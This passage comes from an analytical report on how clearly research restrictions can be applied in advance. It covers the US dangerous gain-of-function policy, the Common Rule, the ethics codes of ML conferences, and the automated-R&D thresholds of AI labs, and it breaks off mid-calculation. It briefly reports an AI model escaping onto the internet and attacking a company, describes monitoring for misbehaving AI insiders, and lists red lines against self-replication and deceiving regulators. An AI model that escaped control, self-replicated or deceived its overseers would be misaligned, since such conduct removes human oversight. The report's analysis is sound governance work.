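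It still leaves two boundaries without numbers. Suppose virologists agree that an experiment has a 15% chance of making a virus spread more easily, and that the consequences could be severe. Two readers who accept the virologists' assessment could still disagree about whether 15% is a substantial risk. One who thinks a substantial risk begins at 10% would call the experiment dangerous and therefore banned, while one who puts the boundary at 50% would send it for review.

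The policy's wording is also inconsistent. It defines the phrase "has the potential", but its definition of potential DGOF uses "could potentially result in". Most readers will probably assume that the drafters meant the same thing by both, but a cautious university lawyer might not, because in ordinary usage even a very unlikely result "could potentially" happen. Elsewhere, the policy requires scientists to halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", so they have to estimate how likely the work is to meet a definition that itself depends on likelihood.

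The tuberculosis project raises a less obvious difficulty. The review zone is for projects whose outcome is uncertain, but this investigator is deliberately trying to produce resistant bacteria. Read literally, the rules bar government funding if severe consequences could follow, because the project then "seeks" a listed outcome. Otherwise the project falls into neither category and is unrestricted. The result therefore depends on that condition, which is the vaguest part of the definition. In practice, an unsure investigator would probably declare the project and let the reviewers decide.

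The policy is also unclear about whether its prohibition is absolute. The drafters introduce it by saying that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", as a red line requires. But their footnote to the definition says the benefit of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, "should be weighed against" the potential harm. If scientists do that weighing to decide whether a project counts as dangerous, the prohibition depends partly on how they judge benefits and harms. Huxiu reports that Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, found the wording on risks and benefits too broad and possibly confusing.

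### The price of each answer

A scientist who wrongly answers "no" risks the five-year exclusion and the loss of current grants, and auditors may check up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Institutions must also accept that their compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which is the language of the False Claims Act. That act lets the government recover triple damages for false claims. The United States Government policy has no penalty for a needless "yes".

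It would be easy to conclude that everyone will over-report, but the arithmetic is less one-sided. Suppose a "yes" delays the project by four months, and every "no" that an auditor rejects brings the full 60 months of exclusion. Let *q* be the chance that an auditor would reject the answer. If auditors check a quarter of the attestations, the average cost of a "no", in months, is

0.25 × *q* × 60 = 15*q*

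That exceeds four months only if *q* is above about 27%. If auditors checked only 5% of attestations, the average delay from answering "no" would stay below four months, however doubtful the answer. A scientist who cares only about expected delay should therefore answer "no" in most cases that seem fairly clear.

Universities have more reason to be cautious. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the university's own and cut funding to many of its laboratories. If the university counts that loss as ten times as large, "yes" becomes the safer answer once *q* passes about 2.7%. The university also bears little of the delay. So the pressure to over-report may come mostly from compliance offices, and a scientist confident that a project is harmless could still struggle to get an official to certify it.

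A "yes" also has risks. Reviewers might decide that the project is dangerous, which would rule out federal funding, and a funder choosing between two good proposals may prefer the one that doesn't need another 90 days. Some scientists will redesign the work or never propose it. One national body serves every agency, so each harmless project that a nervous university sends it takes time from projects that need careful review.

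Officials could reduce most of these pressures without weakening the ban. Mackelprang recommended correcting minor misunderstandings and withdrawing an institution's funding only for significant negligence. The policy specifically mentions deliberate false attestations as a violation but does not exempt honest mistakes. Mackelprang also asked for a right of appeal, but the policy does not set one out.

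### Work done only on a computer

The United States Government policy is much clearer for AI researchers than for microbiologists. It does not restrict purely computational work, even using software to design a new microbe, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. That term roughly covers foreign institutions and people that the US government regards as security risks, and any research in countries it regards as security risks. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition, even if the design came from a computer.

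The prohibition therefore takes effect when work moves from a file to a physical organism, which probably makes it the easiest rule in the policy to know in advance. A doctoral student training a model to predict how mutations affect a virus can tell on the first day that the prohibition doesn't apply, as long as no laboratory is going to build the predicted virus and no entity of concern takes part. If a collaborator later offers to build the virus, both can tell beforehand that building it would break the rule.

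It also permits some alarming work. If two teams design the same more transmissible virus, the ban covers the team that plans to make it but not the one that plans only to publish the sequence, although a published sequence could reach many more people. The drafters knew about the danger. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI and biology, and that in the month before the policy's release the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would apply when somebody tries to turn a design into material. Mackelprang had recommended excluding computational work only "for the time being", while experts were still discussing how hazardous it was.

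It is unclear whether "not prohibited" exempts a computational biologist's work from the whole process or only from the ban, so the biologist could think no attestation is needed while a compliance officer still expects one. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and institutions that take federal life-science money must evaluate all their life-science research against the definitions. This doesn't affect a student whose AI agent only runs machine-learning experiments, because that work isn't life science.

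### Why drop the list?

The government's best argument for a rule about outcomes is that lists of pathogens are incomplete. SARS and MERS were not listed in 2012, and mirror organisms, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth, could not have been on a list of existing pathogens because they don't exist yet. A rule about outcomes can cover a microbe that nobody has named, and it gives a laboratory no reason to switch from a listed microbe to a similar unlisted one.

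Officials also think the older system was too lenient and too hard to follow. The US government's summary of the policy describes earlier policies as "complex and subjective". NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, emphasises that the government has now explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research for the first time. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also praises the independent assessments. Under the 2017 framework, the department that funded the work also reviewed it, so having a separate body do the reviews removes a conflict of interest.

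These are good reasons to change the system, but most of them concern coverage and impartiality. A scientist can face an impartial reviewer and still be unable to predict the decision. The provision most likely to help with this is a modest requirement that the review body publish its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. If the body also explains its reasons, later applicants, though not the first ones, could compare their projects with real cases, and the standard would gradually become easier to know.

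The American Society for Microbiology responded the day after the release, calling the distinction between the two categories "ambiguous as written" and complaining that "the definitions are broad, the penalty for violation is high" (ASM, 2026). The society's members do this research and would lose money under a broad ban, so its objection is unsurprising. But it is right that the distinction is ambiguous, as the 15% example shows. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal also said that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Clearer wording wouldn't settle that disagreement, which is about how strict the rules should be.

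In remarks that SEJ reproduces, Gronvall went further and described the policy as "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. The policy's text doesn't establish that intention, though its broad definitions and heavy penalties could chill research whatever officials intended.

Lipsitch's criticism is more telling because he wants strict controls and had praised the 2024 rules. He complained that nobody could predict how officials would apply the new policy, with possibilities running "from too permissive to too restrictive", SEJ reports. When the executive order appeared in 2025, he was already worried about how the Trump administration would carry it out, though he said he would be "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. If a supporter's opinion of a rule depends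 that much on who applies it, a scientist can't learn what the rule requires from the text alone.

As a possible compromise, Mackelprang's paper suggested replacing the phrase about societal consequences with a list of worrying agents, or with the biosafety level (the grade of laboratory containment) required for a pathogen. A scientist could look up either one. A list would again miss new organisms, but officials could keep the current wording for engineered or unlisted agents and use the list for the rest. The tuberculosis investigator would then at least know whether to ask.

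### The guidance due in November

Funding agencies were supposed to explain the United States Government policy within 120 days, which means by 17 November 2026 if the count starts from the policy's date. It isn't clear that any agency has done so. The deadline itself is also in some doubt, because the policy's opening section allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, keeps flagged projects suspended until the agency sets its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still had the same message in early September. The flagged projects include about 40 that NIH suspended in 2025. Their scientists designed the experiments before the current definition existed and are now waiting for officials to apply it.

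Even complete guidance might not answer the hardest questions. The policy requires agencies to define "roles, responsibilities, and review standards", and an agency could do so with forms and flow charts without clarifying "substantial risk". Investigators would be helped more by a few worked examples on each side of the line, a rough probability for "substantial" and "non-trivial", and a statement on whether computational biologists have to sign. The tuberculosis experiment would be a good first example, because about half of the suspended projects involve that disease.

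## Human-subjects review and publication norms: what the texts say

Institutional review boards work from a much older text than the pathogen committees. US agencies published the Common Rule in 1991 to govern the human-subjects research they support, and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Its coverage depends mostly on facts about the procedure, so a researcher can often tell within minutes whether it applies. The conference codes that apply when AI researchers submit a paper cover many more kinds of harm but forbid very little.

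### Sorting a project with yes-or-no questions

The Common Rule applies only to research involving human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a "systematic investigation" designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and excludes some activities by name, including journalism, oral history and public health surveillance. A human subject is a living individual whose identifiable private information a researcher handles, or about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them.

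The student with the self-running agent could stop there, because nobody collects information about a living person. But suppose the student adds a survey in which 20 programmers rate the agent's ideas and describe their own working habits. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the boards, publishes flow charts for such cases. Using OHRP's *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts*, the student would answer roughly these questions:

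1. Is this a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge? Yes.
2. Is it one of the excluded activities, such as journalism? No.
3. Will the student obtain information about living people by interacting with them? Yes.
4. Does the health department conduct or support the work? If not, its regulations don't apply, though the university may choose to follow them anyway.
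5. Do the people involved only take part in tests, surveys or interviews, or behave in public while someone observes? Yes, they answer a survey.
6. Will the student record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the programmers? If so, the survey may be exempt.

The student can answer nearly all of these from the written plan. The last question also shows that the student can keep the survey simple by not recording names. If the student needs the names, the survey may still be exempt if a leak couldn't reasonably expose the programmers to legal trouble or damage their finances, careers or reputations. If it could, a board can make a limited check of the privacy arrangements. The rule has eight exempt categories, and the others include ordinary classroom research, some reuse of existing data, and taste tests of food.

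Some yes-or-no questions still take judgement. One category covers "benign behavioral interventions", and a study qualifies only if the researcher has no reason to expect it to offend or embarrass participants. People disagree about what is embarrassing. The drafters help by giving examples: playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. The health department, HHS, warns that the charts are "necessarily generalizations", and many successful paths through them end only with "may be exempt".

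Technology can also change which information counts as identifiable. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is, and the Congressional Research Service notes that AI is making it easier to re-identify people from supposedly anonymous data. Agencies must therefore re-examine the definition at least every four years. A researcher with anonymised chat logs can know whether they count as identifiable today, but that may change during a long project.

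A study that isn't exempt goes to the board. The board can use an expedited procedure, without a full meeting, if the study involves no more than minimal risk and is of a kind on a published list. Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Other studies need the approval of a majority at a meeting of the board, which has at least five members, including one from outside the institution. A board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the investigator respond.

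### Who decides that a study is exempt

The regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS advises universities not to let investigators decide alone, because of the potential for a conflict of interest. A researcher who wants to start soon has a reason to conclude that the study is exempt. Many investigators also don't know the regulations in detail.

The advice is less strict than it sounds, because HHS would accept a checklist of easy yes-or-no questions if certain answers clearly meant the study was exempt. The investigator could file the form and begin without waiting for anyone to read it. HHS requires the procedure to lead to correct decisions, and only a test with real studies could show that it does.

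Some universities are more cautious. Under Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* policy, only the board's staff can declare a study exempt, and researchers submit the same application whether or not they expect an exemption. A researcher there might work out the answer in five minutes and still have to wait for permission. The delay probably deters people less than real uncertainty would, because a researcher who expects an exemption has little reason to fear losing the project.

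Talking with the board's staff can also be useful in itself. In *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions*, an article about a 2015 proposal, a review office staff member described researchers with exempt projects who still came back with questions about consent. He worried that they would instead consult a website, say "I'm exempt" and go away.

The categories may soon change. In July 2026, HHS put possible revisions on its regulatory agenda, including wider exemptions for some low-risk research, according to the policy tracker of PRIM&R, a research-ethics association. The agenda entry doesn't change the rule, so researchers still have to use the current categories.

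### The harms a board must leave out

A review board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits. Under the Justice Department's version of the rule, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the board should leave out of those risks any "possible long-range effects" of putting the study's findings to use. HHS has the same instruction at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2).

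The board counts the importance of the knowledge that a study may produce in the study's favour, but must ignore the harm that people might eventually do with that knowledge. If a study could help both doctors and poisoners, the board may treat its value to doctors as a reason to approve it, but must not hold the risk of poisoning against it.

There is still a good case for the instruction. The drafters give effects on public policy as their example of long-range effects. Without the exclusion, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked how politicians might use the results. Boards are also poorly placed to forecast these effects. A nurse, a psychologist and a local resident can judge whether a consent form is honest, but they have no special ability to predict what an algorithm will lead to in ten years.

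Most AI red lines concern these distant effects. People who want to prohibit self-improving AI worry about what it could do to everyone, and hardly at all about volunteers in a laboratory. The student's original project would never reach a board. If the student added the survey of programmers, a board might review the questions, consent and data storage, but it would have to disregard the possibility that other laboratories could use the method to build something uncontrollable. Ethics approval reported in the paper would therefore show only that the board found the student's plans for the programmers acceptable.

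A board can arguably consider one kind of wider harm. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, the federal advisory committee SACHRP recommends that boards try to minimise the risks that research itself poses to living people who aren't subjects. If the student's agent had internet access during the survey and might send abusive messages to strangers, a board could treat that as a risk of running the study. But the recommendation applies to studies that a board already reviews, so it wouldn't bring the original project before one.

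### Conference codes

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a Code of Ethics that covers much of what IRBs leave out, including weapons, surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage. The code remains in the conference's 2026 handbook. Its section on societal harm contains two outright prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity".

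The weapons ban depends on intent, which makes it easy to avoid. A team that improves the aim of armed drones can describe its primary goal as tracking small moving objects, and may even believe it. The ban on facilitating illegal activity is too broad. Read literally, it could cover a better translation model, because fraudsters write to victims in many languages. It also doesn't specify which country's laws count. Reviewers presumably read it more narrowly, but an author can't learn from the text how narrowly.

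Most of the other provisions on societal harm are duties to think or to disclose. Contributors "should consider" whether someone could use their technology to injure or kill people and whether it could cause serious accidents. The code doesn't mention self-improving AI, so the student could comply by thinking about the dangers and writing an honest paragraph on them. The easiest provisions to check concern smaller matters. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, respect dataset licences, and normally avoid datasets that their creators have withdrawn.

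A researcher can read the code before starting but can't get a decision from the conference until much later. According to its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) begins ethics review after submission. The ordinary reviewers flag a paper, ethics reviewers comment on its risks and suggest changes, and the programme committee decides whether to accept it. The main period for ethics reviews in 2026 was 6 to 20 July. The organisers say the process is not punitive and that they reject papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. When they did so, they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

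This leniency keeps false positives and fear of the process low, but it also leaves later researchers with few precedents. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers it sends for ethics review, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the comments. This spares authors embarrassment, but a student looking for earlier decisions on self-improving agents may find none.

The code does require one step during the research. Authors whose work involves human participants must go through their institution's review process, or an informal equivalent if there isn't one. For that part of a project, the conference relies on the IRB system and its more detailed definitions.

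ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code but limits what authors have to foresee. ICML's *Research Ethics* page says authors need not comprehensively address some risks, particularly when people might apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Someone sceptical of an intelligence explosion would put the student's project in that category, while someone who expects one would call the risk entirely foreseeable. The provision works somewhat like the IRB exclusion of long-range effects, except that the author and reviewers decide which effects are too remote.

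ICML is also milder than NeurIPS on weapons. It expects papers on such applications to include a thoughtful discussion of the risks, so the same paper could be barred from one conference and eligible for the other. ICML's page takes its most specific prohibitions from the EU AI Act, such as the bans on building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images and on inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. These are close to bright lines, and authors can check a research plan against most of them. But ICML tells authors to comply "where applicable" and leaves them to work out when the Act applies.

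Researchers who work on language often publish through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). On its responsible-research checklist, authors report, among other things, whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. Authors could read the questions before starting a project, but they answer them at submission, and the reviewers and organisers interpret the answers. The ACL has also adopted a general code for computing professionals, under which researchers "should consider" whether people will use their work responsibly. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) argue in *Thorny Roses* that researchers are ill-equipped to do this without guidance on how to assess effects on society.

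Kaffee and colleagues also tried to write a clearer definition of dual use. They first surveyed language researchers on a broad definition, which covered "any task that can be intentionally used for a harmful (secondary) purpose". Of the 48 who completed the survey, 56% agreed with it, but most found it too vague and wanted to know what counted as a "task" or as "harmful". The respondents were a small group of volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, but their complaint seems fair because almost any task in language technology fits the wording.

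The revised definition covers only malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. That makes it clearer but excludes accidents, such as the student's agent escaping human control when everyone involved meant well. Kaffee and colleagues also aimed their proposed checklist at the later stages of research, because harms are often easier to identify once a model or dataset exists. That is sensible, but it doesn't help someone choosing a thesis topic.

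### Journals and companies

A journal with a dual-use policy typically lets its editors seek specialist advice and refuse a paper if the danger of publishing it seems to outweigh the benefit. Such a policy is a standard that the editors and their advisers interpret, so before starting work a biologist could use it only as a warning that a certain kind of result may be hard to publish.

Companies can decide much sooner. Managers can refuse publication or release only part of a result, as OpenAI initially did with its GPT-2 language model in 2019. An engineer can also ask the person who will decide, which a conference author usually can't. But outsiders often can't read a company's internal rules. Companies also withhold results to keep them from competitors, so an engineer who is refused may not learn whether the work was dangerous.

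### Detailed and narrow, or broad and permissive

| Text | What it forbids | Use before starting | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Starting covered, non-exempt research without a board's approval | Usually easy, from the planned procedure | The board or its staff; the federal department has the final say on coverage |
| NeurIPS code | Research aimed at deadlier weapons; work that facilitates illegal activity | Authors can read it but get no decision | Reviewers and the programme committee |
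| ICML rules | Mainly practices that the law already bans | Easy for the listed practices, hard for other risks | Authors first, then reviewers |
| ACL checklist | Little; it mainly calls for disclosure | Authors can read it but answer at submission | Reviewers and organisers |
| Journal dual-use policies | Publishing a paper whose dangers editors think too great | Useful mainly as a warning | Editors and their advisers |
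| Company approval | Publishing without permission | Possible if managers decide early | Managers |

The Common Rule is clearer partly because it addresses an easier problem. It is meant to protect identifiable people who take part in a study, and a researcher nearly always knows beforehand whether there will be any. A harmless survey may need some paperwork, but the exemptions keep the burden small in most such cases. The rule's narrow scope also produces false negatives, because a project could endanger millions of people without having any human subjects.

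Conference organisers have tried to cover distant harms, for which nobody has found a simple warning sign, mostly by asking authors to consider the consequences of their work. They could instead have named particular methods, such as agents that retrain themselves without human approval, though such a list would miss some dangers and catch some harmless work. A general request is reasonable for a conference that receives papers on every branch of machine learning, but it leaves students to decide alone whether their projects are acceptable.

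## AI lab scaling policies and public red lines: what the texts say

The scaling policies of the large AI companies contain much more about self-improving agents than the conference codes do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define a point at which automated AI research calls for stronger safeguards, though they assess a whole model or company rather than a single experiment.

### Three definitions of automated research

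Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways of reaching the threshold. One is for the company's models to become able to "fully substitute" for all its research staff, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with automation. To establish the acceleration, Anthropic would have to do the following:

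1. Measure or forecast how quickly the overall ability of AI models is improving.
2. Check that this is double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. Decide whether automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing.
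4. Decide whether the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Because yearly gains multiply, two years' progress in one year would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

The comparison in step 2 is the hard part because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already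 crossed the threshold, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The judgement was close even though both organisations had confidential data and were assessing a whole company's progress.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*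 also has two levels, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it.

| Company and level | What the threshold describes | What would show that a model had crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace the research staff, or automation has helped to double the pace of progress | Tests against the staff's work, or a trend in ability compared with an estimate of the trend without AI |
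| OpenAI, High | Help equivalent to a strong engineer for every researcher | A comparison with what researchers could do in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or new generations of model five times as fast | Tests against leading scientists, or several months of development dates |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | A trend in progress, and evidence that AI caused it |
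| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Trials on whole teams' work, with the costs |

OpenAI's test of development time is the most concrete of these, because it requires little more than measuring elapsed time. But nobody can apply it until the fast progress has already happened. Four months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace.

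### How the wording moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatic acceleration. By February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out the lower level, and wrote that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which defined the threshold partly as fitting two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic explained in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in what AI can do.

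In the July revision, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools triple the speed of research but other obstacles cut it to a third, so that progress continues at the old pace even though the company relies heavily on AI. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress might well continue at that pace instead of speeding up. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A doctoral student who started in the autumn of 2024 would have seen five versions of the definition by the end of their second year.

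The most disputed change was to the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the 2023 policy Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company kept a commitment of this kind until February 2026, when it removed the unilateral version. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

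Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic promises to delay its work as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all such competitors can show they have contained the risk and that its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It also says it may pause in other circumstances. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allowed for this pause, but nobody could have predicted it from the text.

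OpenAI also loosened its promises. It had once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's April 2025 framework left room for releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

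Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. By September 2025, the company had dropped that number and referred instead to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Three is probably not the right number, but engineers could have argued about whether a tool was likely to reach it.

### What an engineer can find out

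Suppose an engineer at one of these companies wants an agent to choose the training data for a small model each night and start the next run without asking anyone. The engineer can't tell from Anthropic's threshold whether this is allowed, because the threshold depends on the combined effect of everything the company does. If each project speeds up research by half a percent, about 139 of them together double the pace (1.005¹³⁹ ≈ 2), even though the engineer behind the last one did nothing different from the others.

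Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so an engineer there knows whom to ask. In 2026 Anthropic set up a channel, of a kind university students don't have, where employees can informally ask about potential violations. If the people who run it answer questions about planned work, employees could in effect get a ruling before they start.

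One trigger in the current policy resembles a rule about methods. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any internal model it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", unless it has already analysed comparable risks. The engineer would know from the plan whether the agent works without supervision, although nobody has quantified "large-scale". Crossing this line requires the company to write an analysis, but doesn't require the engineer to stop or to tell anyone in advance.

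An engineer may get more feedback after starting a project. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This monitoring might catch a reckless experiment quickly, but it would be a poor way for an engineer to first learn that the project was unacceptable.

Anthropic can also change the rules at short notice. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an independent trust. The company promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public might first see a new definition on the day it starts to apply. That is tolerable while the policy only governs how executives assess risk, but it would be unfair if the company ever disciplined researchers for crossing the threshold.

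In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, and experts disagreed about whether it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the level might require a more severe break-in, such as deep control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if the attack didn't count, "OpenAI needs to say much more" about how the threshold works. When OpenAI separately announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, it cited expert assessments as well as test results. An engineer would have had little chance of classifying the experiment beforehand if specialists couldn't agree on how to classify the attack after it happened.

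### Why the companies want room for judgement

Anthropic's 2023 policy required evaluations every three months and specified details of how to run them. When the company checked its compliance a year later, it found that one set of evaluations had been three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones without first amending the policy, as the policy arguably required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility.

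This is decent evidence that a detailed rule can produce harmless violations. It is also evidence that the rule was clear, because staff could count the three days without debating what "late" meant. A company that replaces a deadline with a judgement will record fewer trivial breaches, but outsiders will find it harder to identify serious ones.

The argument about tests is stronger. Anthropic stopped committing to particular evaluations in 2024 because tests written in advance could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Outside the company, METR staff have found something similar. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A company can no longer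 learn much about the next model from a benchmark that the strongest model nearly completes.

Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards were "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer to solve this by having outside bodies judge the arguments.

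The companies' other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. Google DeepMind likewise holds that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive makes a related case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

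Companies that profit from the next model have an interest in finding these arguments persuasive. Still, the arguments are reasonable when applied to whether a company should build or release a powerful model, but they don't explain why staff shouldn't have a list of experiments that need permission. A company could keep all its discretion over thresholds and still tell engineers that no agent may retrain itself overnight without a named person's approval. Competitors would learn nothing useful from that rule, and following it would take an engineer one short conversation.

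Anthropic has started to treat the pace of research as a separate question from the safeguards on each model. It plans to publish a framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework might bring the policy closer to researchers' daily work, though a limit on a company's pace would again apply to its research as a whole.

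### Public red lines

Scientists outside the companies have written shorter and stricter texts. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks, and agreed on five red lines. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers left the choice of limits to governments but gave examples on their website.

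| | Limits on uses | Limits on what a model does or can do | Limits on research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement (2024) | None | Copying or improving itself without human approval and help; seeking undue power; substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction; carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself; deceiving its designers or regulators about these abilities | None stated separately |
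| Global Call (2025), examples | Control of nuclear weapons; autonomous killing; mass surveillance; impersonating humans | Releasing uncontrolled cyberattack agents; deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction | Developing systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down at once |

A limit on uses, such as a ban on putting a language model in charge of missiles, hardly affects the student, who wouldn't do that anyway. Most limits on a model's behaviour don't help the student much, because before training the student could only forecast whether the model would break them.

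The Beijing line on self-improvement is more useful than the rest because it mentions human approval. The signatories also count creating new systems of similar or greater ability as improvement. If the student's agent tunes small image classifiers, that seems to be permitted, because the classifiers are much less able than the agent. Retraining a copy of itself each night without anyone's approval seems to be forbidden. The student could work this out from the plan in a few minutes, which isn't possible with the scaling policies.

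The signatories in Beijing wrote that no system should be *able* to improve itself without approval. An agent that can write training code, and has access to its own weights and enough processors, may have this ability whether or not anyone uses it. On that reading, the student might break the rule by downloading a strong open-weight model, even if a human approved every change. The signatories presumably had more dramatic cases in mind. They also don't say what counts as approval. A supervisor could agree in advance to a year of unattended runs, which is probably not the kind of approval the signatories hoped for.

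The Global Call's example has a similar problem with the word "significantly", but it explicitly covers development as well as deployment, which makes it a red line for research, at least in outline. Neither text has a committee to interpret it or a penalty for breaking it, and the organisers of the Global Call would say this is why governments need to act. For now, a conscientious student can use the two texts as a guide to what worries senior people in the field, but can't use either to settle whether a borderline project is acceptable.

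### Counting operations

The clearest bright line in AI is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption for a particular model, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

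California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

Neither number is a red line. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ operations in Europe or California if it meets the duties that come with it. But the numbers show how easy a prohibition of this type would be to apply. Suppose the student rents eight processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and runs them without a break for a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

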